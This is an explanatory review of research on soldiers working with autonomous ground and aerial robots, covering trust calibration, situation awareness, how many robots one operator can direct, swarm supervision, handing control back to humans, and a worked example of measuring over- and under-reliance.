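# Autonomous Ground and Aerial Robots as Teammates for Soldiers: Trust, Information Displays, Division of Tasks and Responsibility

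## What a mixed human-robot unit is and how it is studied

A mixed unit is a military unit in which soldiers and robots carry out a mission together. The US Army calls it a human-machine integrated formation. The robots may be vehicles, walking machines or drones, and the soldier who steers a robot or gives it tasks is its operator. Research on such units is mostly in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Some research in ethics and law also examines who is responsible for what the unit does.

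A rifle squad about to enter a building might first send in a four-legged robot, which one soldier steers through the door and up the stairs while the others wait outside. If the video shows an empty landing, the squad leader has to decide whether the picture is good enough to send people up, knowing that the camera may have missed a corner, the radio link may lag, and the operator is reading a small screen in bad light. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes this kind of arrangement in the US Army's first experimental robot platoon, where the operators of four-legged robots sometimes joined the squad entering a building and told it what was behind the next wall or at the top of the stairs.

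### The machines

An infantry company at Fort Moore in Georgia began to set up that platoon in September 2023. It had 18 soldiers: four in the headquarters, five in an air section and nine in a ground section. Its largest ground robot was a carrier for infantry soldiers' loads, with an added autonomy kit and mounts for cameras, smoke generators or a machine gun. Each carrier needed two soldiers, one to drive and one to lead the team and fire the weapon. The four-legged robots were unarmed and did reconnaissance. The platoon also had a small rolling robot that a soldier throws into a room, and drones that sent live video to the platoon or company.

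Robotic combat vehicles are a heavier class. The Army once planned three sizes, the largest between 20 and 30 tons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. It later narrowed the plan to one light model, a scout and escort that a soldier would control remotely, as Lacdan (2024) reported in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. The Army then wound the programme down because of cost and doubts that an expensive vehicle could survive among cheap explosive drones, and turned to expendable machines, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. Some of the US field evidence on mixed units therefore comes from prototypes of a vehicle that soldiers will probably never receive.

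### How much the robot does alone

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it does without a human decision. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take the usual view that autonomy is a spectrum. Teleoperation, in which a person continuously steers the robot remotely, is at the low end. The experimental platoon used it for its four-legged and throwable robots. In waypoint navigation, the operator marks points on a map and the robot travels between them on its own. The platoon's operators could fly their reconnaissance drones in either mode. At the high end, the robot chooses its own route or next action. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued this for off-road driving in its RACER programme. RACER's software depends less on satellite positioning and preset paths, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles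 Can Navigate Without GPS*.

It is better to assign a level of autonomy to each task than to the whole machine. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration with four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. One vehicle climbed a hill using satellite images and stopped when it detected a possible target, and two others then moved up in support. The driving was highly autonomous, but the decision to launch an explosive drone was left entirely to a human operator, who could review what the vehicles had found. A task's level of autonomy can also change during a mission, by human choice or by a preset trigger, which researchers call variable autonomy.

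The level of autonomy changes what the squad on the stairs has to rely on. With a teleoperated robot, a fellow soldier has looked at the landing, and the squad relies on a camera, a radio link and that soldier's eyes. If software has labelled the landing empty, it is possible that no one has looked at it. A finding about trust in the first arrangement may not hold in the second, even with the same robot.

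Most units in 2026 seem to have worked near the low end, with teleoperation for ground robots and a mixture of hand control and waypoints for drones. The evidence for this is indirect and doesn't include a count of units. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the Army's new office for autonomous systems, described the problem his office exists to fix as units operating their unmanned systems one-to-one, without a network or common control. *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany* (Toropin, 2026) opens with one soldier, one controller and one drone at US exercises in late summer 2026, where the training unit had 1,900 drones. One-to-one operation could still involve a robot that drives itself, but it is far from giving a robot an order and having it carry out that order on its own.

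### Tool or teammate

A robot teammate takes tasks and acts on them with some independence, whereas a person steers a tool throughout. By this definition, the four-legged robot on the stairs is a tool, even if its unit belongs to a "human-machine teaming" programme. Hepworth and colleagues see the roles of machines in command structures shifting from tools to teammates as the machines become more capable and soldiers become more familiar with them.

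Some researchers think it is a mistake to call a robot a teammate. Klein and colleagues (2004) set demanding conditions for automation to be a "team player": the parties must be able to predict and redirect one another, must maintain a shared understanding of the work, and must have in effect agreed to work together. Groom and Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack the humanlike mental models and the sense of self that teams depend on, and that human teams may end up rejecting them. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling a machine a teammate leads designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools under human control, and that it obscures the fact that only people can be responsible.

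Military doctrine strengthens the objection. Many Western armies say they follow mission command, in which a commander states the intent and leaves the method to subordinates. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, this requires commander and subordinate to trust each other. A commander can trust a robot to reach a grid reference, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the robot to trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues asked which principles of mission command a machine can meet, and for several they answered "Yes and No", depending on the context and the machine's role.

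"Teammate" is still a fair description of the practical interdependence between a squad and a robot that scouts on its own. The squad has to hand tasks over to the robot, keep out of its way and notice when it is stuck, none of which a rifle requires. The word becomes misleading when it suggests loyalty or shared blame, and most of the critics' arguments are against that use.

### Trust and reliance

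The vocabulary for the squad leader's problem comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three behaviours: using automation, misusing it by relying on it too much, and disusing it by neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Their fourth term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result.

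In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A soldier's trust is therefore a belief or attitude about whether the robot will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of using the robot or following its output. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect it. A squad leader may doubt the video but still send people up because the squad cannot stay in the street.

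Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the current task and conditions. Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity, that military studies often leave out. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in the robot's ability. When resolution is high, a large drop in performance produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. For example, a soldier might trust the four-legged robot's camera in daylight but discount it in smoke.

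Over-reliance means following the robot when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Both depend on whether the robot is right as well as on what the soldier does, so researchers cannot detect over-reliance in an experiment where the robot never errs, even if participants follow it blindly.

Behaviour alone can also be a misleading measure of trust. When the experimental platoon sent its ground robots ahead to make first contact with the enemy, soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots could do so. Young and Winstead treat this as a problem of tempo, with two groups moving at different speeds. They may be right, but it also looks like under-reliance on the robots, and they report no measure of trust that could distinguish between the two explanations.

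### Situation awareness

Situation awareness covers the whole situation the robot and the soldiers are in, whereas trust concerns the robot. Mica Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, such as an open door on the landing. Level 2 is understanding what they mean for the goal, for example that someone may have gone through the door since it was last checked. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, for example that anyone on the stairs in the next minute will be exposed to that door. Endsley treats decisions as separate from all three levels, because a person can have complete situation awareness and still choose badly.

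A robot can improve one level of situation awareness and reduce another. The operator in the stairwell scene perceives more of the building than anyone else in the squad, but perhaps less of the street behind. Researchers who test a new display therefore ask people what they saw, what they understood and what they expected to happen next.

### How researchers study mixed units

Most of the controlled evidence comes from simulations. Participants, often students or other civilians, work through scripted missions on a screen while the experimenter varies one thing, such as how often the robot errs or how much it explains, to isolate its effect. Simulations cannot put participants in real danger, however. Hepworth and colleagues argue that some civilian knowledge carries over to the military, because searching for disaster survivors resembles surveillance. But combat brings injuries, broken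 communications and stress that change how people decide, so not all of it carries over.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden or undeclared human controls a robot that participants treat as autonomous. This lets researchers study robots more capable than any that exist and choose when the robot makes each mistake. But the robot acts with human judgement and timing, so the results show how people respond to a machine they believe is autonomous, which may differ from how they would respond to one that actually is. Studies at military academies, such as the West Point robot study discussed under "Introducing a robot to a unit", fall between laboratory and field research.

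Field exercises put serving soldiers and working machines on real ground, and they are good at exposing a bad plan. Lacdan reported that in July 2024 a US cavalry troop tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles, found that it needed a third, and reorganised before its next exercise in September. One troop's experience can reveal such a problem, but measuring how much robots improve a unit's performance would require running the same mission several times both with and without them. Young and Winstead report "tremendous success" for their air section against an opposing force, but they offer no such comparison, and they are writing to share the experience of the force that ran the trial.

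### The state of fielding in late 2026

In March 2025 the US Army planned to field its first human-machine platoons by 2027 (The Washington Times, 2025). Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gave the same date and described armoured and infantry versions, each with ground and air robots. First, soldiers were to take two platoons' worth of upgraded robots to the National Training Center between October and December 2026. The general in charge told Breaking Defense that he wanted one operator to control four robots (*Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative*, 2025).

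It is doubtful that the plan still holds in that form. Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) described the future of the programme's contracts as "up in the air" in December 2025, and the Army's acquisition chief was to decide during 2026 which parts to keep. In February 2026 the Army activated Gibbs's office. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), the briefing that introduced the office, assigns missions such as reconnaissance, breaching and resupply to teams aligned with three divisions, and does not name the human-machine formation programme. It lists Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, who had explained that programme to Shephard Media, as head of the resupply and protection team. The aim of mixed formations has evidently survived, but the 2027 date for the platoon comes from statements made before the reorganisation and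 is unconfirmed.

In a smaller project, the Army chose six companies in August 2026 to provide robots that carry supplies to forward infantry and can evacuate casualties, with an assessment in an Army unit due in early 2027 (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week pilot course, held in February 2026, for officers and sergeants who will lead units with ground and air robots.

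The autumn's tests involved more autonomy than anything in these plans. The Fort Knox demonstration answered a request from US European Command, which wanted to know whether such vehicles could look for the enemy ahead of its troops. On 12 November, at Grafenwoehr in Germany, drones launched from an unmanned ground vehicle struck a target autonomously, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). Singsit (2026) notes in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* that the Army was weighing options for future formations. Such demonstrations show that the machines worked on the day, but they give very little evidence of whether a tired platoon would use them well.

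Ground robots have become routine in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces completed 31,398 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Nearly every brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion. The great majority of the missions are supply runs, because drones overhead have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The mission count comes from a system that awards units points towards new equipment for each successful mission, so it leaves out failures, and units have a reason to log everything they can.

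Most of those robots were probably steered by a person. As late as December 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer presented a 17-hour front-line route driven by AI as the first operation of its kind in the world (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Three weeks earlier, the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" a world first.

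## Dividing the tasks between soldiers and robots

Whoever sets up a unit of soldiers and robots has to decide which tasks the robots take, how much of each task they do alone, how many people direct them, and when a person takes back control. These choices constrain one another. If a commander wants one soldier to direct four robots, most of them cannot be teleoperated. A robot that needs help every few seconds will occupy a soldier full time, even if it is meant to drive itself.

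### Which tasks go to the robots

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports the results of questionnaires that the US Army Armaments Center gave to soldiers between December 2023 and September 2024 at demonstrations, live-fire events and exercises against a live opponent. Eighty-eight soldiers answered 15 open questions about fully autonomous weapons, and 140 rated ten statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or unarmed. The soldiers proposed that autonomous systems scout for enemy positions, carry loads such as supplies and casualties, clear routes ahead of troops and support an attack with fire. They also saw a use for armed robots at the front to make first contact with the enemy, but they put more emphasis on supporting soldiers than on replacing them.

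Most of the soldiers pictured the systems at company level or higher, where more experienced leaders would oversee them and the company could lend them to whichever platoon or weapons squad needed them. This preference concerns autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence on whether each squad should have its own unarmed load carrier. Mezzacappa does not report how many soldiers named each role, so the list shows the range of ideas but not which were most common.

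The Army's experimental robot platoon came to a similar view on pooling. Young and Winstead propose a specialist platoon in the infantry battalion, which would either support a company as one unit or split into two nearly identical halves. They consider it less effective to lend out the air and ground elements separately, because one leader should coordinate the drones and the ground robots. A squad that borrows a robot for one mission probably has little time to learn what it can and cannot do, a drawback of pooling that neither source measures.

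In 2026 the Army also tried robots in obstacle breaching, where engineers open a lane through mines, ditches or wire, often under fire. *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026) describes training at Fort Hood, Texas, in which robotic vehicles scouted, laid smoke and breached obstacles. The brigade's operations officer wanted robots to lead the initial wave. One combat engineer put his life expectancy in a breach at "about 8%", without giving a source. The danger explains why engineers would hand over this task before many easier ones. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg planned drone routes in August for a breaching trial that also involved autonomous trucks, mine detection and robotic breaching equipment.

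| Role | Soldiers' proposals (Mezzacappa) | Experimental platoon (Young and Winstead) | Breaching trials (Connery; Oliverio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find enemy positions early | Drones watch routes; four-legged robots check buildings | Vehicles scout the obstacle |
| Carrying loads | Supplies and casualties | Secondary: load carriers usually had guns instead | Autonomous trucks |
| Clearing the way | Lead through dangerous areas | Not a main role | Mine detection, smoke and breaching |
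| Supporting fire | Cover an attack | Armed carriers, directed like machine guns | Not described |
| First contact | Armed forward elements | Ground robots ahead of the rifle platoons | Robots lead the initial wave |

The three columns overlap most on sending robots where soldiers are most likely to die. Danger is a reason to want a robot to do a task, but it doesn't show that the robot can do it. Neither account of the breaching trials gives the number of attempts, failures or human interventions. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach under fire while their operators are out of sight. It plans an assessment for early 2027, which may provide better evidence.

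A single role, such as reconnaissance, can be split between soldiers and robots. Its tasks include driving, pointing the camera, picking out objects and judging what they mean. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), an Army Research Laboratory review, recommends automating information filtering more readily than the choice of actions with serious consequences. Its example is software that detects an object but leaves a person to judge its importance. In the Fort Bragg trial, a counter-drone turret similarly needed human authorisation to use its weapon. The section "Deciding who is responsible when soldiers and robots share a decision" covers who may lawfully give such authorisation.

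### Delegating actions, procedures or goals

A soldier can delegate a task to a robot in more or less detail. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard et al., 2024) distinguishes delegation by single actions, by preset procedures and by goals. The appropriate form depends on how autonomous the robot is. Each form moves work from the soldier to the robot but also gives the soldier new tasks.

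A soldier can control a robot through single actions, telling it to turn left, go forward or stop. The robot needs little intelligence, but the soldier supplies all the perception, judgement and timing and can do almost nothing else meanwhile. This form of control also depends on a good radio link. The experimental platoon's ground robots could not work far from their operators, but Young and Winstead found that a drone relaying the signal extended the robots' range.

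A preset procedure lets a soldier order many actions with one command, such as a command to search the outside of a building. Researchers often call these procedures "plays", after the rehearsed moves of American football. The soldier has to know what each play involves, recognise when it suits the situation and notice when it no longer does. The robot has to carry out the whole sequence, get around ordinary obstacles and report when it fails. A squad can rehearse with plays because it knows roughly what the robot will do next.

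When soldiers delegate a goal, they specify the result and leave the method to the robot. For example, they might order it to find out whether a bridge is intact without specifying a route. The robot must be able to plan, and to replan if the road is blocked. Soldiers must state limits that a human scout would take for granted, such as staying off the skyline. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) note in *RoboLeader* that people's decisions may depend on "implicit goals" that nobody has programmed into the robots.

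Goal delegation also makes correct behaviour harder to recognise. Kox and colleagues give the example of a drone that rightly leaves its planned course to avoid a collision but does not tell its operator. The operator sees only a drone going the wrong way, and may take manual control and lose the benefit of delegating the task. Explanations can help, and "Showing soldiers what the robot intends and why" covers the experiments on them.

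These forms can be combined. Barnes and colleagues describe a Defense Department research project on defending a coastal base, in which a coordinator suggested a play and planning software then chose the vehicles and their routes. The operator could adjust the plan or pick a different option. Delegating the procedure while keeping a say in its details seems a sensible compromise as long as planning software is good at choosing routes but poor at understanding a commander's purpose.

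The soldiers in the Armaments Center's questionnaires leaned towards direct control. They preferred joysticks and console-style controllers, asked for emergency stops, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. Barnes and colleagues cite tests from 2014 that support this doubt. Commercial speech software recognised 70 to 80 per cent of commands to small robots when its vocabulary was limited to the task, but only about 5 per cent when the vocabulary was much larger. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so these percentages are out of date, but gunfire and shouting are still a problem.

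The soldiers' most frequent requests, however, were for systems that are simple, reliable and do not slow the unit down. A joystick is simple to understand, but it occupies the person holding it. Letting the robot drive itself most of the time and keeping the joystick for difficult moments can satisfy both wishes, but only if soldiers can take over quickly and safely, which turns out to be difficult.

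### How many robots one person can direct

The standard estimate is called fan-out: the number of robots that one person can direct effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again, which includes understanding the robot's situation and deciding what to do as well as entering the command. (Olsen and Goodrich call this quantity interaction effort, because most of it is mental.) The formula is:

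**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Suppose a ground robot can drive for 90 seconds without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Each robot takes up 30 seconds of a 120-second cycle, so the operator can direct 120 / 30 = 4 robots. The general in charge of the Army's human-machine formations said he wanted this ratio. If the robot enters rubble and its neglect time falls to 15 seconds, the operator can direct 45 / 30 = 1.5 robots, which in practice means one robot, with a third of the operator's time left over.

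For a teleoperated robot, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one. The experimental platoon's ground section had fewer than one robot per soldier. It had nine soldiers for three armed carriers and two four-legged robots, because each carrier took two people and the section needed its own leader. Two of the soldiers could also fly small drones when their four-legged robots were idle. Fan-out covers only the people who direct robots, so a planner has to add those who command, shoot and repair.

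Olsen and Goodrich warn against pursuing neglect time for its own sake. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it is less useful. A more intelligent robot may also need such elaborate instructions that the extra interaction time cancels the gain. For this reason, they measure task performance separately.

#### What the formula leaves out

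The operator in the example can help each robot without delay only if the robots need help one at a time. If two stop together, one has to wait. Cummings and colleagues added this waiting time to the formula, which *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives as neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. With an average wait of 15 seconds, the number of robots the operator can handle falls from four to 90 / 45 + 1 = 3.

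Robots may also wait because the operator does not notice that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* found that this loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of simulated aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent. Even with highly automated aircraft that acted unless the operator intervened, the number fell by 36 per cent, which would reduce four robots per operator to two or three.

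Switching attention between robots also takes time. If the operator needs ten seconds to get back into each robot's situation, on top of the 30 seconds in the example, each robot takes 40 seconds of every 120 and the operator can direct three. An operator who also spends half the time watching the street for their own safety can direct only half as many, which in practice means one robot. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements, but they show how a soldier who could direct four robots from a desk can end up directing only one in the field.

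Barnes and colleagues object, more basically, that neglect and interaction times are useful only if an operator can predict when each robot will need attention, and combat is too volatile for that. The robots are also likely to have trouble together, because smoke, jamming or a minefield will affect all four at about the same time. Neglect time then falls for the whole group when the soldiers most need it to be long. A unit that measures neglect time on an open road and uses the result to plan a breach will assign too many robots to each operator. It would do better to measure in the hardest terrain it expects and staff for that.

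#### How well the formula predicts

Crandall and Cummings tested several versions of the calculation with 12 people, mostly students, who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots fetched objects from a maze, which "blew up" at the end and destroyed any robots still inside. Participants chose destinations, adjusted routes and found cities on a map, a task that stood in for identifying objects on video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

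The number of objects that teams collected rose with the number of robots, up to six, and then levelled off. Teams with six or eight robots clearly lost more of them than teams with two or four. Scores were highest with between four and six robots. This optimum depends on counting a lost robot as equal to one object, and an army with cheap, expendable robots might accept more losses and give each operator a larger group.

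None of the four methods predicted the result consistently. The basic formula gave a larger answer when the measurements came from a larger team, because neglect time rose with team size while interaction time barely changed. People with two robots corrected even small detours, while people with eight left them alone until they reached their destinations. A trial with two robots per operator will therefore underestimate how many the operator could manage, and the unit may conclude that it needs more people than it does. The version with waiting time varied less but predicted too few robots. The basic formula's predictions fell in the right range when the measurements came from six or eight robots, which suggests that it works best as a rough check on a team close to the size the unit intends to use.

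Trust also affects the fan-out calculation. Olsen and Goodrich observe that an operator who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time even though the robot is the same. Fan-out is therefore specific to the operator and the robot, and it may rise with experience.

Other simulations found a different best number of robots. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008) found that performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) used a literature review to build a model with a similar pattern, in which each added vehicle contributes less and total performance eventually falls. This pattern seems reliable, but the best number depends on the task, the interface and the robots, so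 neither "four to six" nor "eight" can serve as a general staffing rule.

### RoboLeader and the supervision of swarms

One way around the limit is to put a software agent between the operator and the robots. The Army Research Laboratory's RoboLeader plans and revises routes for several robots, and the operator accepts or changes its suggestions. In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues had 30 people from the Orlando area look for ten insurgents and ten roadside bombs through the robots' cameras. Half of the participants had RoboLeader, and everyone worked once with four robots and once with eight.

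RoboLeader shortened the missions by about 13 per cent, from 23.8 minutes to 20.7, but did not significantly increase the number of targets people found. Participants found fewer of the ten insurgents with eight robots than with four, whether or not they had RoboLeader's help. With it, they found an average of 7.0 with four robots and 5.5 with eight. Without it, they found 6.7 and 5.0. With eight robots, they also answered questions about the situation less well and reported a higher workload.

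This result makes sense if watching video was what limited the operator. RoboLeader took over route planning, but the robots could not recognise targets, so a person still had to watch every video feed. Automating a task lets an operator control more robots only if that task was what took up the operator's time. A unit planning reconnaissance with eight robots should therefore work out who will watch the video feeds before deciding who will drive.

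People with RoboLeader also clicked to enlarge the robots' video images less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as complacency. The number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found, so some of the clicks they skipped may have been unnecessary. Still, the result suggests that help with driving can change how carefully people look.

Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, then varied how much the agent did. Twenty-eight people used four ground robots to corner a slow-moving truck, whose position a drone showed on their map. When they entered every waypoint themselves, 63 per cent succeeded. When they chose only the end points and RoboLeader worked out the routes, 96 per cent succeeded. The figure was 86 per cent when they also had a display of how well the robots were closing in, and the same when RoboLeader recommended the end points too. The three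 assisted conditions averaged 89 per cent.

A more detailed score of how well the robots blocked the truck's escape was highest when RoboLeader did the most. But nearly all the improvement in whether people caught the truck came from automating the routes, and letting RoboLeader choose the end points too made no visible difference. The truck moved at about three miles an hour, which gave people plenty of time to choose end points themselves, so full automation might have helped more with a faster target. Participants also reported a lower workload with RoboLeader, but they found about the same share of insurgents in the video as without it, a little under two thirds.

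Both experiments are good evidence about which part of the work the agent makes easier, but because they tested civilians at a desk, they are poor evidence for how many robots a soldier could direct in the field.

#### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) makes the largest claim, answering its title question "Yes!". In November 2021, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a team in a DARPA programme had two trained commanders take shifts, one at a time, directing a mixed swarm of small ground robots and drones. An algorithm that combined sensor readings with a model of visual demand classified their workload as overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. The commanders often crossed the overload threshold but completed their missions.

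This is consistent with the studies in which eight robots were too many, because the commanders did not direct a hundred robots individually. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and tested it in simulation. During the mission, a commander started parts of the plan or called a play, such as surveying a building, and software assigned nearby robots with suitable cameras. Drones with low batteries automatically swapped with others. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander could adjust a play slightly, much as a quarterback does. Much of the interaction time in the formula was therefore spent before the mission, and each remaining command covered many robots.

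The conditions also favoured the commander. The robots identified people, bombs and clues by reading printed markers, which software recognises far more easily than the real things. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a command post near the exercise area and had no other job, and a soldier in a stairwell could not work that way. The figure of 3.2 per cent is an average over the measured periods, so there could have been bursts of overload at the most important moments. The trial is strong evidence that one trained person can supervise a hundred robots from a protected place using rehearsed procedures, but very weak evidence about whether a rifle squad could do the same.

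The phrase "one person" also leaves out the rest of the staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another swarm team in the same programme, lists five human roles. A swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the robots directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into commands, watched the situation and reported to the commander. The other three roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support personnel. The team compares its commander to a platoon or company leader, which fits the soldiers' wish for experienced oversight at company level.

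Separating command from operation gives the leader time to think about the mission, but the leader and the operator then have to talk to each other. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) reports an experiment that linked performance to how far operators specialised, and suggests that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity. Adding people also stops helping when there is too little work to share. For a small unit, separate roles seem worth having once the leader must also command soldiers, because no version of the fan-out formula accounts for an operator who also commands a platoon.

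### When control passes back

Few missions suit one level of autonomy from start to finish. At Fort Hood, engineers usually gave a vehicle a satellite-navigation point and let it drive there. If the ground became too narrow or difficult, the operator took over with a controller. Barnes and colleagues call this form of variable autonomy "adjustable" because a person triggers the change. They reserve "adaptive" for systems in which the trigger is a preset event or signs that the operator is overloaded. In a mixed-initiative system, people and software share decisions during the mission, and either can start a change within agreed limits.

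Human triggers leave the decision to someone who knows the mission, but that person has to notice the problem in time, and an overloaded operator is likely to notice it late. Automatic triggers avoid this problem but may change the robot's behaviour when the soldier doesn't expect it. Barnes and colleagues therefore describe an agreement, made before the mission, on whose decision takes precedence in which circumstances. For instance, a robot might avoid collisions without permission, while a person can still intervene to prevent an attack on friendly troops. In missile defence, the operator can override the automation up to a time limit, after which the system acts by itself because a person could no longer respond fast enough.

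Handing control from the robot to the soldier is usually more dangerous than the reverse. Software tends to hand over a task when it is hardest, and the person who takes over has been doing something else. Suppose a vehicle stops between two walls and the engineer picks up the controller. The engineer perceives the walls at once on the video but takes longer to understand the situation, because the vehicle may already have scraped a wall or caught a wheel on something the camera cannot see. Projecting what will happen if the vehicle reverses is harder still. An operator who had driven the vehicle there would know most of this.

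Kox and colleagues write that people working with a robot mostly lack the time, skill or attention to interpret such information during an operation, or the precision to take over the robot's task. The 36 per cent reduction that Cummings and Mitchell found even with highly automated aircraft is consistent with this, because people who intervene only in exceptional cases still lose track of the situation between interventions. A soldier can always take over a vehicle with a working joystick and radio link, but whether the soldier can do so well depends on what he or she was doing during the previous minute.

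The number of robots can also change suddenly when some fail or rejoin. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. When it shrank by only a few, their reported workload stayed higher than the new size would explain, as if the earlier effort had carried over. An operator who has just lost two robots may therefore need a moment before taking on a new task.

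Hunt and colleagues' suggestion to introduce robots gradually is reasonable. Their suggestion to use large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload is hard to recommend, since participants described big jumps as stressful or disorienting, and the study compares averages without reporting statistical tests. The study's task, spotting a missing drone in a short clip, is also much simpler than taking control of one.

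Handing control from a robot to its operator is safer if the robot can wait. A ground vehicle that stops gives its operator time to look around, as in the Fort Knox demonstration, where a vehicle halted when it detected a possible target. But a vehicle that stops in the middle of a breach can block the lane for everyone behind it, and a small drone can wait only until its battery runs out. For such tasks, the operator has to start paying attention before the robot reaches the difficult place. A unit can test its arrangement by interrupting operators at unannounced moments in training and timing how long each one takes to give the first correct command. If that takes 20 seconds and the robot can safely wait for only five, the operator should follow that robot continuously through the difficult stretch while someone else directs the operator's other three robots.

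## Measuring whether soldiers' trust matches the robot's ability

An operator's decision about when to take control of a robot depends partly on how much the operator trusts it. Researchers usually measure trust by asking soldiers to rate it, often on a scale from one to seven. A unit average of 5.5 doesn't show whether that trust is calibrated to the robot's ability. It may be too low for a robot that is almost always right and dangerously high for one whose camera fails in smoke. To check calibration, researchers also need to know how often the robot was right and which of its outputs the soldiers accepted.

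### A worked example

Suppose a robot recommends a route 100 times, and a soldier accepts or rejects each recommendation. Eighty of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. The soldier decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

In this example, a robot makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Soldier A accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 6 wrong ones is also correct, so Soldier A makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions. Soldier B accepts 80 per cent at random, which on average means accepting 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones and making 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions. A soldier who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the soldier accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that the soldier rejects.

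| | Soldier A | Soldier B | Blind acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Over-reliance | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 68 | 80 |

Soldier B makes the worst decisions, because B is no more likely to accept a right recommendation than a wrong one. But B accepts recommendations exactly as often as the robot is right, so a researcher who compared only those two percentages would call B perfectly calibrated and A too trusting. Soldier A can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but not very well. A rejects six wrong recommendations and four right ones, and so makes only two more correct decisions than a soldier who accepts every recommendation.

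Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that following a wrong route does ten times as much harm as refusing a right one. If refusing a right route counts as 1 unit of harm, Soldier A's mistakes total 14 × 10 + 4 = 144, Soldier B's total 176, and blind acceptance totals 200. Refusing every route would do the least harm, at 80, so this robot isn't good enough for the task, however well the soldiers' trust matches its record.

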